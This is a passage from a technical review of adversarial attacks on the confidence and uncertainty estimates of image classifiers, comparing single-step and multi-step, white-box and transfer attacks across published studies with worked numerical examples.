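The step length starts at 0.001 and shrinks separately for each image. Each check requires one extra forward pass. A confidence attack that keeps the label could use the same procedure if step 3 also checked that the predicted class hasn't changed. This would combine rejection with shrinking, and an accepted step could no longer overshoot.

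The next table shows how much the checks mattered on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, at a budget of 0.03. It lists error rates among predictions that pass the threshold. Because of the extra forward pass, 200 steps with backtracking take about as much computation as 300 without it.

| Attack | Start | Steps | Confidence-calibrated network | Ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
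| Plain PGD | Original image | 300 | 2.6% | 30.8% |
| With momentum | Original image | 300 | 2.6% | 38.1% |
| With momentum and backtracking | Original image | 200 | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| The same | Original image | 1,000 | 22.8% | 49.9% |
| The same | Original image | 2,000 | 23.3% | 50.1% |
| The same | Random | 2,000 | 5.2% | 51.8% |

An error of 2.6% on the confidence-calibrated network means the attack failed completely, since another attack that got no altered image past the threshold produced the same figure. Plain PGD had no effect in 300 steps, but with backtracking and 1,000 steps it raised the error almost ninefold. Stutz and colleagues plotted the objective for five images and found that backtracking stopped it from oscillating and raised its values overall.

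Random starts, which usually help PGD, were much worse against this network. Its predictions are nearly uniform away from the original image, so the gradient there is probably of little use. Even the best single run, at 23.6%, was far from the worst case, since picking the most confident result for each image from 84 runs of seven attacks gave 39.1%.

The objective was just as important. On SVHN, PGD on the cross-entropy gave the confidence-calibrated network an error of 94.9% without a threshold, but none of the altered images passed the threshold. The attack lowered the probability of the true class without raising that of any wrong class enough to pass.

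### A thousand steps and a larger budget

Stutz and colleagues give no rule for choosing the step at large budgets, but one of their tests shows why the choice matters. They attacked MNIST networks within ℓ2 balls of radius 1.5 and 3. The table gives the error among accepted predictions for a network with ordinary adversarial training, where half of the training was on clean images.

| Attack | ε = 1.5 | ε = 3 |
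|---|---|---|
| PGD on confidence, 1,000 steps | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| PGD on cross-entropy, 200 steps | 2.0% | 11.5% |
| Black-box attacks combined | 0.8% | 80.1% |

At the larger budget, about 80% of the images had confident errors within reach, but the 1,000-step attack on confidence found almost none of them. Short steps may explain much of this. If the ℓ2 attack also started with a step of 0.001, then 1,000 steps could move an image by at most 1.0. Starting from the original image, the attack could not reach the edge of either ball, so doubling the radius would not affect the result.

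PGD on the cross-entropy could move much further because its steps started at 0.05. It still missed most of the errors, so short steps can't be the only problem. When black-box attacks beat white-box ones, it is a sign that the gradients are masked, and more steps of the same kind won't necessarily overcome that.

When the radius doubled, the confidence-calibrated network's error without a threshold under the 1,000-step attack fell from 5.5% to 4.9%. The difference is about six images in 1,000, too few to prove much. On SVHN with the ℓ∞ budgets, where the steps were long enough, the error among accepted predictions under the same attack rose from 38.5% at a budget of 0.03 to 45.2% at 0.06.

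*Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) studies attacks that change the labels given by networks for forensic image analysis. In preliminary experiments, running an iterative attack until it reached a set level of distortion was a poor way to control its strength, because more distortion didn't always make the attack stronger. Its attacks instead run until the wrong class reaches a chosen confidence, and are reported as failures if it never does. ACE has no such check on the score.

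### No direct test of the 2021 suggestion

A search of preprints found no multi-step version of ACE tested over a range of budgets. The attacks by Emde and colleagues are the closest in method, but their ImageNet results cover only two budgets and measure calibration error. *Calibration Attacks* sweeps the right budgets but uses a different kind of search, and it also measures calibration rather than selective risk.

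When researchers report AURC under PGD, the attack usually targets the label. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), 20-step PGD raises the AURC of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 3.4% to 23.4%. Accuracy also falls from 85.1% to 54.7%, so a random ranking of the attacked predictions would give an AURC of about 45%. The scores still rank predictions much better than chance, and much of the increase in AURC comes from the larger number of errors.

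*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies the confidence that a language model states in words or numbers in its answer. Altered prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) can seriously distort these statements, but they can also change the answers. Changes to a prompt's text also have no direct equivalent of a pixel budget, so these attacks can't show whether smaller gradient steps would have helped ACE.

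## Multi-step attacks on variance, entropy and Dirichlet evidence

A softmax score comes from a single pass through the network, so a white-box attacker can compute its gradient exactly. Dropout variance and entropy depend on many random passes, so the attacker has to estimate their gradients. Most attacks on these scores also drop the rule that the predicted label must stay the same. This simplifies the search because the attacker can use the whole cube of allowed perturbations, and PGD's ordinary projection works again.

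### Estimating a gradient from random passes

Suppose S passes give the predicted class probabilities p₁ to p_S, with mean p̄. The gradient of their variance V is

∇V = (2/S) Σₛ (pₛ − p̄) ∇pₛ

Each term shrinks as its pass approaches the mean, so the slope flattens when the passes begin to agree. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, minimise the logarithm of the variance, which they found worked better. The gradient of ln V is ∇V/V, which is much larger than ∇V when V is small. But dividing by a positive V doesn't change the gradient's sign, so in exact arithmetic a sign step would be the same for V and ln V. Any benefit must come from rounding or implementation details.

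Entropy has a different problem, which is that estimates from a few passes are too low on average. Suppose each pass of a two-class model gives the first class a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. The true mean is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69. Two passes agree half the time, and the estimated entropy is then 0.33. When they disagree it is 0.69, so the average estimate is only 0.51. An attacker who uses few passes therefore follows the gradient of a slightly different function from the one the user relies on.

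Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) address this kind of bias in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. One attack moves an average prediction μ towards a target G by minimising (μ − G)². The gradient, 2(μ − G)∇μ, is a product of two averages, and estimating both from the same random samples would bias the result, so they draw separate samples for each. Another attack reshapes the whole predictive distribution. Its gradient contains a ratio of averages, and estimates of that ratio are biased for any finite sample. They remove this bias with randomly chosen correction terms computed from larger samples.

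### Three ways to lower uncertainty

Ledda and colleagues tested three objectives, all of which make the model look more certain:

- The minimum variance attack (MVA) lowers the variance between passes.
- The auto-target attack (ATA) raises the mean probability of the most likely *wrong* class.
- The stabilising attack (STAB) raises the mean probability of the most likely class, right or wrong.

They also define an attack that raises uncertainty, but did not run it.

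They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and attacked Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of five networks. The attack was PGD with 150 steps of 0.002 and 30 passes per step, or 4,500 passes per image, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The direct version of ACE, by comparison, took one gradient from ten passes. The PGD steps could cover a distance of 0.30, almost ten times the largest budget, so the attack could easily reach the edge of the budget. For dropout, they estimated variance and entropy under attack from 100 passes.

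On dropout, STAB lowered both variance and entropy more than the other two objectives did. Neither STAB nor MVA reduced accuracy, although neither constrains the label. This makes sense for STAB, because raising the probability of the predicted class moves an image away from the decision boundary.

### Uncertainty that rises before it falls

ATA has to move a correctly classified image across the decision boundary, where the passes disagree most. A two-class model with two dropout passes illustrates this. Its margin, the original class's logit minus the other class's, always differs by 2 between the passes.

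| Mean margin | The two passes | Mean probability | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.999 and 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.000008 | 0.02 |
| 4 (start) | 0.993 and 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.0004 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.953 and 0.731 | 0.842 | 0.012 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.053 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.269 and 0.047 | 0.158 | 0.012 | 0.44 |
| −4 | 0.047 and 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.0004 | 0.12 |
| −6 | 0.007 and 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.000008 | 0.02 |

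STAB lowers the variance from 0.0004 to 0.000008 by moving the margin from 4 to 6. To reach the same variance, ATA has to move the margin five times as far, from 4 to −6, and the variance rises at first.

Ledda and colleagues took ATA from Carlini and Wagner, who used it in 2017 against a defence that flagged adversarial images by their dropout variance. The defence had caught 96% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with 1% false alarms. ATA evaded it 98% of the time but needed unusually large perturbations, as one would expect from its two phases.

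Whether the rise shows up in the results depends on which image the attack saves. A label attack normally counts an image as a success once the model misclassifies it. When Ledda and colleagues saved images by that criterion, uncertainty first rose with the budget and then fell. In the example, a budget that takes the margin to −1 would change the label but raise the variance to about 0.036, nearly 90 times its starting value. When they instead always saved the image with the lowest uncertainty, uncertainty fell consistently as the budget grew.

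So a 150-step attack can also do worse with a larger budget over part of the range. Keeping the image with the lowest uncertainty found during the attack fixed this here, but it doesn't make ATA efficient. With a small budget, that image may just be the original. Even at 8/255, ATA did not always match STAB, for example when Ledda and colleagues added dropout to a network already trained without it.

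### Why aiming at a class beat aiming at variance

Unsurprisingly, STAB lowered entropy more than MVA did. MVA only reduces the variance between passes, which can be low even when every pass gives an uncertain answer. If every pass gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the variance is zero but the entropy is still 0.61.

STAB's lead on variance itself is harder to explain. Ledda and colleagues argue that STAB stabilises the passes by pulling them all towards a common answer. The arithmetic supports this, because if the mean probability of one class is m, the variance summed over all classes can't exceed 1 − m², and so must approach zero as m approaches 1.

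STAB also has a more useful gradient. When each pass is nearly certain and leaves a small probability q for the other classes, the slope of STAB's cross-entropy with respect to the logits is about q, while the slope of the variance is of order q², which is more easily lost to rounding. The variance gradient also depends on the differences between passes, which probably makes it noisier than the gradient of their mean. Ledda and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

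They found something similar in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. Uncertainty was hard to lower with MVA along the edges of objects, where the predicted class changes abruptly. Pushing every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background, removed the edges and lowered both variance and entropy.

ACE had shown the same pattern with one step, as the softmax gradient usually distorted dropout variance more than the variance's own gradient did.

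### A ranking test on images with no right answer

Lower uncertainty isn't necessarily harmful, because AURC stays the same if every image's variance falls by the same factor. Ledda and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 600 CIFAR-10 images mixed with 900 from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The networks could predict only CIFAR-10 classes, so every prediction on a CIFAR-100 image was wrong. The attack lowered uncertainty only on the CIFAR-100 images, much as ACE raises confidence on wrong predictions.

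As ε grew, rejecting the most uncertain predictions removed fewer CIFAR-100 images, and eventually the models rejected CIFAR-10 images first. These results are useful to compare with ACE's dropout tests, where the drop in damage at the larger budget probably came mostly from wrong predictions. The budgets also overlap, since 1/255 to 8/255 is about 0.004 to 0.031 and ACE weakened somewhere between 0.0005 and 0.05. But these networks and images were much smaller than those in the ImageNet tests, and the attack left correct predictions alone.

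The same study attacked DUQ, which needs only one pass and measures uncertainty by how far an image's features lie from the nearest class centre. Its uncertainty quickly became less useful at small perturbation budgets, but larger budgets did not bring accuracy on the mixture down to zero. Ledda and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images may be hard to move very close to a class centre. A simpler explanation is that the attack took only ten steps of 0.001. It could therefore move a pixel by at most 0.01, or 2.6 levels, from its original value, so every budget from 3/255 upwards would give the same perturbations.

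### Are ensembles the weakest or the strongest?

Ledda and colleagues were surprised to find that deep ensembles were the least robust of the methods they tested. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attacks reduced the variance of an ensemble to about 10⁻⁶, but that of networks trained with dropout only to about 10⁻⁴, although the two had started at similar levels. Dropout also tended to be the most robust method in the test with CIFAR-100 images.

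Ensembles had looked stronger under ACE. At ε = 0.0005, an ensemble of ten had less than half the AURC of the networks ranked by dropout variance, although the two methods were tested on different networks with different error rates.

Much of the conflict may come from the different budgets. The smallest budget in the 2023 tests was 0.0039, nearly eight times 0.0005. By ε = 0.005, the ensemble under ACE had lost its lead. The results of the two studies may therefore be consistent, with ensembles resisting very small perturbations and failing under larger ones.

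The direction of the attack differs too. ACE also lowers confidence on correct predictions, and an ensemble could resist that and still be easy to push into agreeing on a wrong answer.

The number of steps probably matters too. An ensemble of five is a fixed set of networks, so an attacker with 150 steps can fit the perturbation to those exact networks. A single gradient step gives the attacker much less opportunity to do this. With dropout, the perturbation has to work on random passes that the attacker has never seen. Ledda and colleagues suggest that a larger ensemble would be more robust, and Galil and El-Yaniv's had ten members.

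Differences in metric explain less of the gap between ensembles and dropout. A variance of 10⁻⁶ in one method and 10⁻⁴ in another doesn't show which method ranks inputs better, but ensembles also did worse than dropout in the ranking test.

### Attacks on Dirichlet models

A Dirichlet model outputs its evidence in one pass, so the attacker has an exact gradient again. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) attacked four such models: PostNet, PriorNet, DDNet and EvNet. Their main objective was differential entropy, which is highest when the Dirichlet distribution is flat and all probability vectors are equally likely. They also attacked the total evidence and the mutual information between the label and the class probabilities.

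One version of the attack raises uncertainty on familiar inputs, and the other lowers it on unfamiliar ones. Both are meant to stop the model from distinguishing the two. Kopetzki and colleagues used PGD within ℓ2 balls of radius 0.1 to 4 on two image datasets and two tabular datasets (Segment, which describes image regions, and Sensorless, which describes electric motors).

The next table shows how well differential entropy separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs when the attack lowered uncertainty on the unfamiliar ones. Scores are AUC-ROC in per cent, the chance that an unfamiliar input gets higher uncertainty than a familiar one. A lower score means the attack did more damage.

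| Model and data | No attack | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet, Sensorless | 85.3 | 57.2 | 27.3 | 31.5 | 86.7 | 99.5 |
| PostNet, Segment | 99.2 | 92.1 | 41.5 | 24.9 | 41.0 | 80.8 |
| EvNet, Sensorless | 74.2 | 45.3 | 19.6 | 9.6 | 12.1 | 26.0 |
| PriorNet, Sensorless | 28.1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 41.0 |
| PostNet, CIFAR-10 | 87.0 | 71.0 | 33.5 | 30.3 | 26.2 | 19.4 |

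On Sensorless, an attack with a radius of 0.5 made PostNet worse than guessing, but a radius of 4 made it almost perfect, better than with no attack. This reversal is much larger than any in ACE's results, and it happened with a multi-step attack on the quantity the user relied on.

Kopetzki and colleagues attribute PostNet's good scores at large radii to its method of estimating the density of the training data, which works better on tabular data than on images. That may explain why the search failed, but a radius of 4 still allows the perturbations that did so much damage at 0.5. PGD must have moved past them, perhaps into regions so far from the training data that the evidence was almost zero and the gradient gave little guidance.

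For this attack and measure, damage grew with every increase in radius on both image datasets. The reason may be the size of the change to each value. A radius of 4, spread evenly, changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.07 in normalised units, each of the 49 attributes in Sensorless by 0.57, and each of the 18 in Segment by 0.94.

When the attack instead raised uncertainty on familiar inputs, PostNet seemed to recover on Sensorless if measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which rose from 36.0 to 46.0 as the radius grew from 0.5 to 4. AUC-ROC rose only from 7.8 to 8.2. AUC-PR gives more weight to the top of the ranking, so a few unfamiliar inputs with very high uncertainty can raise it while most of the ranking stays wrong.

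Kopetzki and colleagues compared FGSM with PGD only for label attacks. At a radius of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, FGSM did very slightly better. At a radius of 4, PGD cut PostNet's accuracy to 0.3% and PriorNet's to 5.1%, while FGSM left them at 15.6% and 46.8%.

Images attacked with PGD were also harder to detect by their uncertainty. At a radius of 4, PostNet's AUC-PR for telling attacked images from clean ones was 73.8 under FGSM and 31.2 under PGD. With equal numbers of attacked and clean images, a completely reversed ranking gives 30.7, so PostNet was more certain about almost all the attacked images than about the clean ones. But more steps didn't always help the label attack. On Sensorless, PostNet's accuracy under PGD rose from 4.0% at a radius of 0.5 to 11.3% at 4.

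### What adversarial training does

Kopetzki and colleagues also trained the models on PGD images, made either to change the label or to raise differential entropy. Neither kind of training helped PostNet much. With familiar inputs attacked at radius 0.5, its AUC-PR for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers was 22.4 after ordinary training, 21.0 after training on label attacks and 21.7 after training on uncertainty attacks. The strange recovery on Sensorless also persisted after both, with an AUC-PR above 99 at radius 4.

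Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, are more optimistic. They ran 150-step PGD on 23 published robust networks, once to lower the entropy of the softmax output and once to raise it. They call the difference between the two results the uncertainty span. A narrow span means an attacker can't move the entropy far in either direction.

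| Networks | Budget | Narrowest average span | Widest average span | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.335 | 0.920 | 2.30 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 1.348 | 2.272 | 6.91 |

The table leaves out one CIFAR-10 network with a span of 0.149, which the paper marks as unreliable because its gradients are probably masked.

These spans are well short of the maximum, but all 23 networks had adversarial training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the training contributed. Resistance to label attacks is also an imperfect predictor of a narrow span. The network with the narrowest span in the table had 52.5% accuracy under label attack, while the one with the widest span on CIFAR-10 had 63.9%.

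The paper's theoretical argument concerns two classes. If the true probability of a class is z and an attacker can shift the model's output by β, the best output for a robust model is

z − β(2z − 1)

For z = 0.9 and β = 0.1 this is 0.82, so adversarial training makes the model less confident than it should be. Ledda and colleagues conclude that such a model is harder to push into overconfidence, because its entropy must fall further to reach any given low value. But a higher starting entropy also leaves an attacker more entropy to remove, and the proof that entropy is higher does not establish that the span is narrower.

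Most of these networks were underconfident before the attack, like the adversarially trained network that Emde and colleagues attacked. The attack that raised confidence therefore brought the signed calibration error closer to zero in 18 of the 23 networks.

The same paper tested rankings by adding unfamiliar images to CIFAR-10 and perturbing only those images to lower their entropy. AUC-ROC fell at 4/255 and again at 8/255 in all 12 combinations of six networks and two sets of unfamiliar images. With images from ten CIFAR-100 classes, one network's AUC-ROC fell from 0.830 to 0.764 and then 0.676. The network with the largest drop went from 0.840 to 0.587 and then 0.348, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

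*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* proposes evidential adversarial training, which includes an attack on evidence in the training. PGD searches for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters, and the network learns to keep them stable. The paper measures selective prediction with AUGRC, the area under the curve that Traub and colleagues prefer. This curve shows the number of errors among the predictions kept, divided by the total number of predictions. For an error rate e, a perfect ranking has an AUGRC of e²/2. The last two columns below use this formula and are not from the paper. All values are percentages for one CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack at 8/255, with basic data augmentation.

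| Training | Accuracy | AUGRC | AUGRC of a perfect ranking | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.63 | 12.32 | 11.70 | 0.62 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.85 | 11.26 | 9.75 | 1.51 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18 | 11.27 | 9.60 | 1.67 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 55.38 | 10.70 | 9.95 | 0.75 |

Evidential training has the lowest AUGRC. It ranks its errors better than TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT, two strong earlier methods. Under attack, its advantage over standard adversarial training comes from making fewer errors, since the standard adversarially trained network's ranking is slightly closer to perfect.

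These tests used label attacks, whose objective doesn't reward making a wrong answer more confident once the label has changed. The paper reports only accuracy across budgets, so its results can't show whether a stronger attack on the evidence would do more damage as ε grows.

Attacking the evidence during training also mattered little. When the training attack targeted the label instead, AUGRC averaged over clean and attacked images was 6.38, slightly better than the full method's 6.67, and accuracy was 71.26%, slightly below the full method's 71.51%. The penalty for changes in the evidence was essential, as average accuracy dropped to 20.11% without it. Other evidential models may also need careful tuning. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training can become ineffective, depending on how strongly the loss penalises evidence for wrong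 classes.

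## Perturbations computed on one model and used on another

A black-box attacker maximises the damage to a proxy and hopes that the target suffers too. This breaks the fourth premise, that the attack computes its perturbations on the model under attack. Let D̂(δ) be the damage that a perturbation does to the proxy's score, and D(δ) the damage it does to the target's. A perfect search finds

δ̂(ε) = the allowed δ with the largest D̂(δ)

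By the nested-set argument, D̂(δ̂(ε)) can't fall as ε grows. But the user of the target experiences D(δ̂(ε)), which has no such guarantee.

Suppose an attack changes one pixel by t, which lowers confidence by 10t − 62.5t² on the proxy and by 8t − 100t² on the target. At the original image, the slopes are 10 and 8, so the proxy looks useful for choosing a perturbation to use on the target.

| Budget | Best change for the proxy | Confidence removed, proxy | Confidence removed, target |
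|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.175 | 0.12 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.375 | 0.12 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0 |

Beyond 0.04, increasing the damage to the proxy reduces the damage to the target. More steps can't help, because the search already finds the best perturbation for the proxy. An attacker who could read the target's scores could ensure that a larger budget never does less damage by recording which perturbation hurt the target most, but ACE's black-box attacker sees only the predicted class.

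### One step against many in label attacks

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between four ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception v3 trained from different starting points, a third version with a different activation function, and Inception v4. They attacked 1,000 images on each network with a budget of 16 levels, then tested the other three networks on the perturbed images.

They measured the error rate and the transfer rate. The error rate is the share of all attacked images that the second network gets wrong. The transfer rate is the share of images that fooled the first network and also fool the second, out of all those that fooled the first. The table averages their figures over the four networks and the twelve pairs.

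| Attack | Error rate, attacked network | Error rate, other networks | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 51% | 54% |
| BIM | 76% | 46% | 39% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | Over 99% | 31% | 12% |

The order of the attacks reverses when the images are used on another network. These networks misclassify roughly 22% of images without an attack, so the strongest attack in the table adds only about nine points to the error rate on another network. When Kurakin and colleagues used that attack on the network it was computed for, its damage grew more consistently with the budget than that of the other attacks.

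FGSM leads BIM by 15 points in transfer rate but by less than five in error rate, although it is ahead in all twelve pairs. Selection probably explains part of the difference between the two gaps. BIM fools the first network on more images, including difficult ones that FGSM can't change, and these difficult images are less likely to fool a second network. The error rate is the better guide for an attacker who perturbs every image, as ACE does.

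Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of one network, but did not study this further. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, repeated the finding, citing the earlier work. They also compared the directions of one-step and multi-step perturbations on an ordinary Inception v3 and found an average cosine of only 0.13, so it isn't surprising that the two kinds transfer differently.

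A one-step attack can cause more errors when it uses another model's gradient instead of the target's own. Tramèr and colleagues tested a one-step attack towards the least likely class on 10,000 images. On the ordinary Inception v3, the network's own gradient gave an error rate of 69.6%, against 43.8% for the best proxy model. On an adversarially trained version, its own gradient gave 26.6% and the gradient of an ordinary Inception v4 gave 36.3%. Adversarial training had made the network's gradient misleading near the image, so the Inception v4 gradient, which didn't have that flaw, worked better.

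In these tests, perturbations transferred more often with a larger budget. For all three attacks, when Kurakin and colleagues raised the budget from 8 to 16 levels, the number of images that fooled the first network grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the second grew by more than 20%. The last budget increase in ACE's black-box tests, from 1.3 to 13 levels, overlaps this range, so the crossings in ACE's risk-coverage curves are not a general feature of transferred perturbations.

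### Momentum and input variation

If BIM overfits to the proxy, taking more steps at a fixed budget should make its images less effective on other models. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, tested this by attacking Inception v3 with one to ten steps and a budget of 16 levels, then trying the images on Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. BIM's success on these networks gradually declined as the number of steps rose.

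Their remedy keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along its signs:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇J(xₜ) / ‖∇J(xₜ)‖₁, xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

With μ = 0 this is BIM. With μ = 1, the value they used, every earlier gradient counts as much as the latest one, so a slope that appears at only one point on the path has little influence. With this setting, success on the other networks stayed high as the number of steps grew. This is the best evidence that the problem lies in how BIM uses its steps, not in iteration itself.

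With input variation, the attack may randomly resize and pad the image at each step before computing the gradient, so the perturbation has to work on many slightly different versions. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* compares this method with other multi-step attacks on networks that detect manipulated photographs. In one test, the proxy and the target are different networks trained to recognise resized images, and the attacker wants a resized image to pass as an original.

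The attacks without input variation run until the proxy's wrong answer leads by a chosen margin in logits. With a margin of zero, they stop just past the proxy's decision boundary, and 0.4% of the resulting images fool the target. Larger margins need larger changes. The next table shows success rates on the target at three sizes of change, converted from the paper's distortion measure to approximate root-mean-square levels per pixel.

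| Attack | About 2 levels | About 4.3 levels | About 7 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 66.2% | 82.4% | 83.8% |
| BIM with momentum | 63.6% | 84.6% | 82.2% |
| PGD | 65.2% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| BIM with input variation | 33.8% | 77.0% | 87.6% |

In two rows, a larger change does slightly less damage. The C&W attack shows a bigger fall, from 85.2% to 80.4%, as its average change grows from about 2.8 to 5.1 levels. The paper's explanation is that some images cross the target's boundary twice. They enter the wrong class and leave it on the far side, while the proxy still misclassifies them with growing confidence. This is the same effect as in the one-pixel example, but in a real network and at sizes within ACE's black-box range. The evidence is thin, though, because each rate comes from only 500 images, so the fall is six images for PGD and 24 for C&W.

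Only input variation gained much from the last increase, but it started far behind and never caught up in the tests on detecting added noise. In one of those tests, it fooled the target on 21.4% of images after 30 steps, while plain BIM run with a large margin reached 88.2% with less distortion.

Momentum made little difference in most of these tests. The paper suggests that the steps were so small that successive gradients were nearly the same, which left momentum little to smooth. The attack also used μ = 0.2, far below the value of 1 that worked on ImageNet.

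Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, found a much steeper fall on handwritten digits. They computed perturbations on three ordinary proxy networks and used them on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had the same architecture. The attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class. When they raised the margin C&W had to reach on the proxies from 50 to 70, success on the target dropped from 92.9% to 34.8%. C&W may often have failed to reach the larger margin even on the proxies, which would explain some of the drop.

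Their PGD results are closer to a budget sweep. They tried every ε from 0.1 to 1.0, using 40 steps scaled to each budget. Success with the chosen class peaked at 68.5% at ε = 0.6. At ε = 1.0 the attacker can replace the image with any other, including a real example of the chosen class, so the strongest possible attack would succeed every time.

### From ViT to ResNet

There is much less evidence on confidence attacks. *Calibration Attacks* includes one transfer test. Obadinma and colleagues ran their underconfidence attack on a vision transformer (ViT) with a perturbation budget of 0.05, then tested a ResNet-50 on the resulting CIFAR-100 images.

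| Attack | Fall in average confidence, ViT | Fall in average confidence, ResNet-50 | ECE, ViT | ECE, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.064 | 0.051 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.211 | 0.187 | 0.277 | 0.196 |
| Square Attack | 0.478 | 0.136 | 0.572 | 0.104 |

Square Attack did about twice as much damage as PGD on ViT but about half as much on ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, PGD kept nearly nine-tenths of its effect on confidence, while Square Attack kept less than three-tenths. On its face, this supports the idea of iterating ACE, because a multi-step gradient attack on confidence transferred well between two very different architectures.

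But the attack checked labels only on ViT, and the published figures suggest that PGD changed many of ResNet-50's labels. The paper also reports the Kolmogorov-Smirnov calibration error, which sorts predictions by confidence and takes the largest gap between the running totals of confidence and of correct answers. For PGD on ResNet-50 it is 0.194, almost the same as the ECE. The two agree this closely only if nearly all of the error is overconfidence or nearly all of it is underconfidence, and accuracy then differs from average confidence by about 0.19. Average confidence was 0.729, so accuracy must have been near either 0.92 or 0.54. ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.88 before the attack, so 0.54 is far more likely.

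If so, the PGD images made ResNet-50 overconfident, because its accuracy fell further than its confidence. The same calculation for Square Attack gives an accuracy of 0.88, so its effect was smaller but it was a genuine confidence attack.

A second test supports this reading. Obadinma and colleagues ran the ViT images through an ensemble that averages ViT and ResNet-50. Under PGD, the ensemble's average confidence was 0.637 and its ECE was 0.048. Accuracy can't differ from average confidence by more than the ECE, so it was at most 0.685. By the same rule, it was at least 0.892 before the attack. PGD therefore lowered the ensemble's accuracy by at least 20 percentage points, although the low ECE makes the attack look almost harmless.

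ACE's label check on the target would have caught these changes, and it is unknown how much of PGD's effect would remain with that check. The test also didn't include a one-step attack or random noise of the same size, and such noise alone might lower ResNet-50's confidence. It used only one budget, so it can't show whether damage grows with ε. Obadinma and colleagues did not test the transfer of overconfidence because they judged that accurate models leave little room for it, so there is no evidence on the half of ACE that probably lost strength.

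### Proxy ensembles and matching architectures

Averaging the gradients of several proxies helps because the parts unique to each proxy partly cancel. Suppose every network's gradient is the sum of a part shared by all networks and a unique part three times as long. Suppose also that the unique parts are at right angles to the shared part and to one another. The cosine between one proxy's gradient and the target's is then 0.10. Averaging three proxies raises it to 0.16 and averaging ten raises it to 0.23, but it can't exceed 0.32 however many proxies are averaged, because the target's gradient has a unique part too.

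Real ensembles show similar gains. Sharma and Chen's PGD attack made the target model predict the chosen class for 41.2% of images when it used one proxy and 68.5% when it used three. When any wrong class counted as success, one proxy was enough for 99.7%. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that combining momentum with an ensemble of proxies transferred even better, and that momentum attacks won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition.

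When Galil and El-Yaniv attacked their ensemble of five ResNet50s, the curves crossed over a wider range of coverages with a proxy of the same architecture (above 0.45) than with one of a different architecture (above 0.8). A matching proxy shares more with the target, so the range ought to have been narrower if poor transfer caused the crossing.

The single networks show a similar pattern. Raising the budget from 0.005 to 0.05 increased AURC by 34% to 71% for the four networks whose architecture differed from the proxy's, but by only 5% for ResNet50, which had the same architecture as the proxy. ResNet50's AURC was about 78% of its worst possible value, so it could have risen further.

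This fits overshoot better than poor transfer alone, which would produce the opposite pattern. An attack computed on a proxy that closely resembles the target behaves more like a white-box attack, and the white-box attacks on dropout variance lost strength at the same budget. However, the crossings for the ensemble are slight, and the matching proxy's attack had already done much of its damage by 0.005, so a longer step could add less.

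### What iteration could do for black-box ACE

More steps are most likely to help when the proxy matches the target. If a single large step overshoots on both models, recomputing the gradient on the proxy should correct the path for both. If the proxy differs from the target, the attack may correct the path only for the proxy, and a larger budget lets it move further along that path. Judging by attacks on predicted labels, momentum, input variation and an ensemble of different proxies would all reduce that risk.

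Right and wrong predictions may also respond differently. Lowering confidence in a right answer resembles an ordinary label attack that stops early, since the perturbation can favor any other class. Raising confidence in a wrong answer differs in the black-box case because ACE computes the proxy's score for the class the target predicts, which the proxy may not predict.

VGG16 classifies 73.5% of the images correctly and an ensemble of ten ResNet50s classifies 77.8% correctly, so the ensemble must be right on at least 16% of VGG16's mistakes, and probably on many more. To raise the score on those images, the attack has to push the proxy from the right class towards one particular wrong class. Attacks that aim at a particular class transferred worst in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues and by Sharma and Chen. Those results may be too pessimistic here, because other networks usually assign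 a reasonable probability to VGG16's wrong answers, but not to the least likely class.

Selective risk falls at high coverage because of low-ranked wrong predictions like these. A multi-step attack could therefore raise AURC by lowering the scores of correct predictions more effectively, and still leave the crossing in place or widen it.

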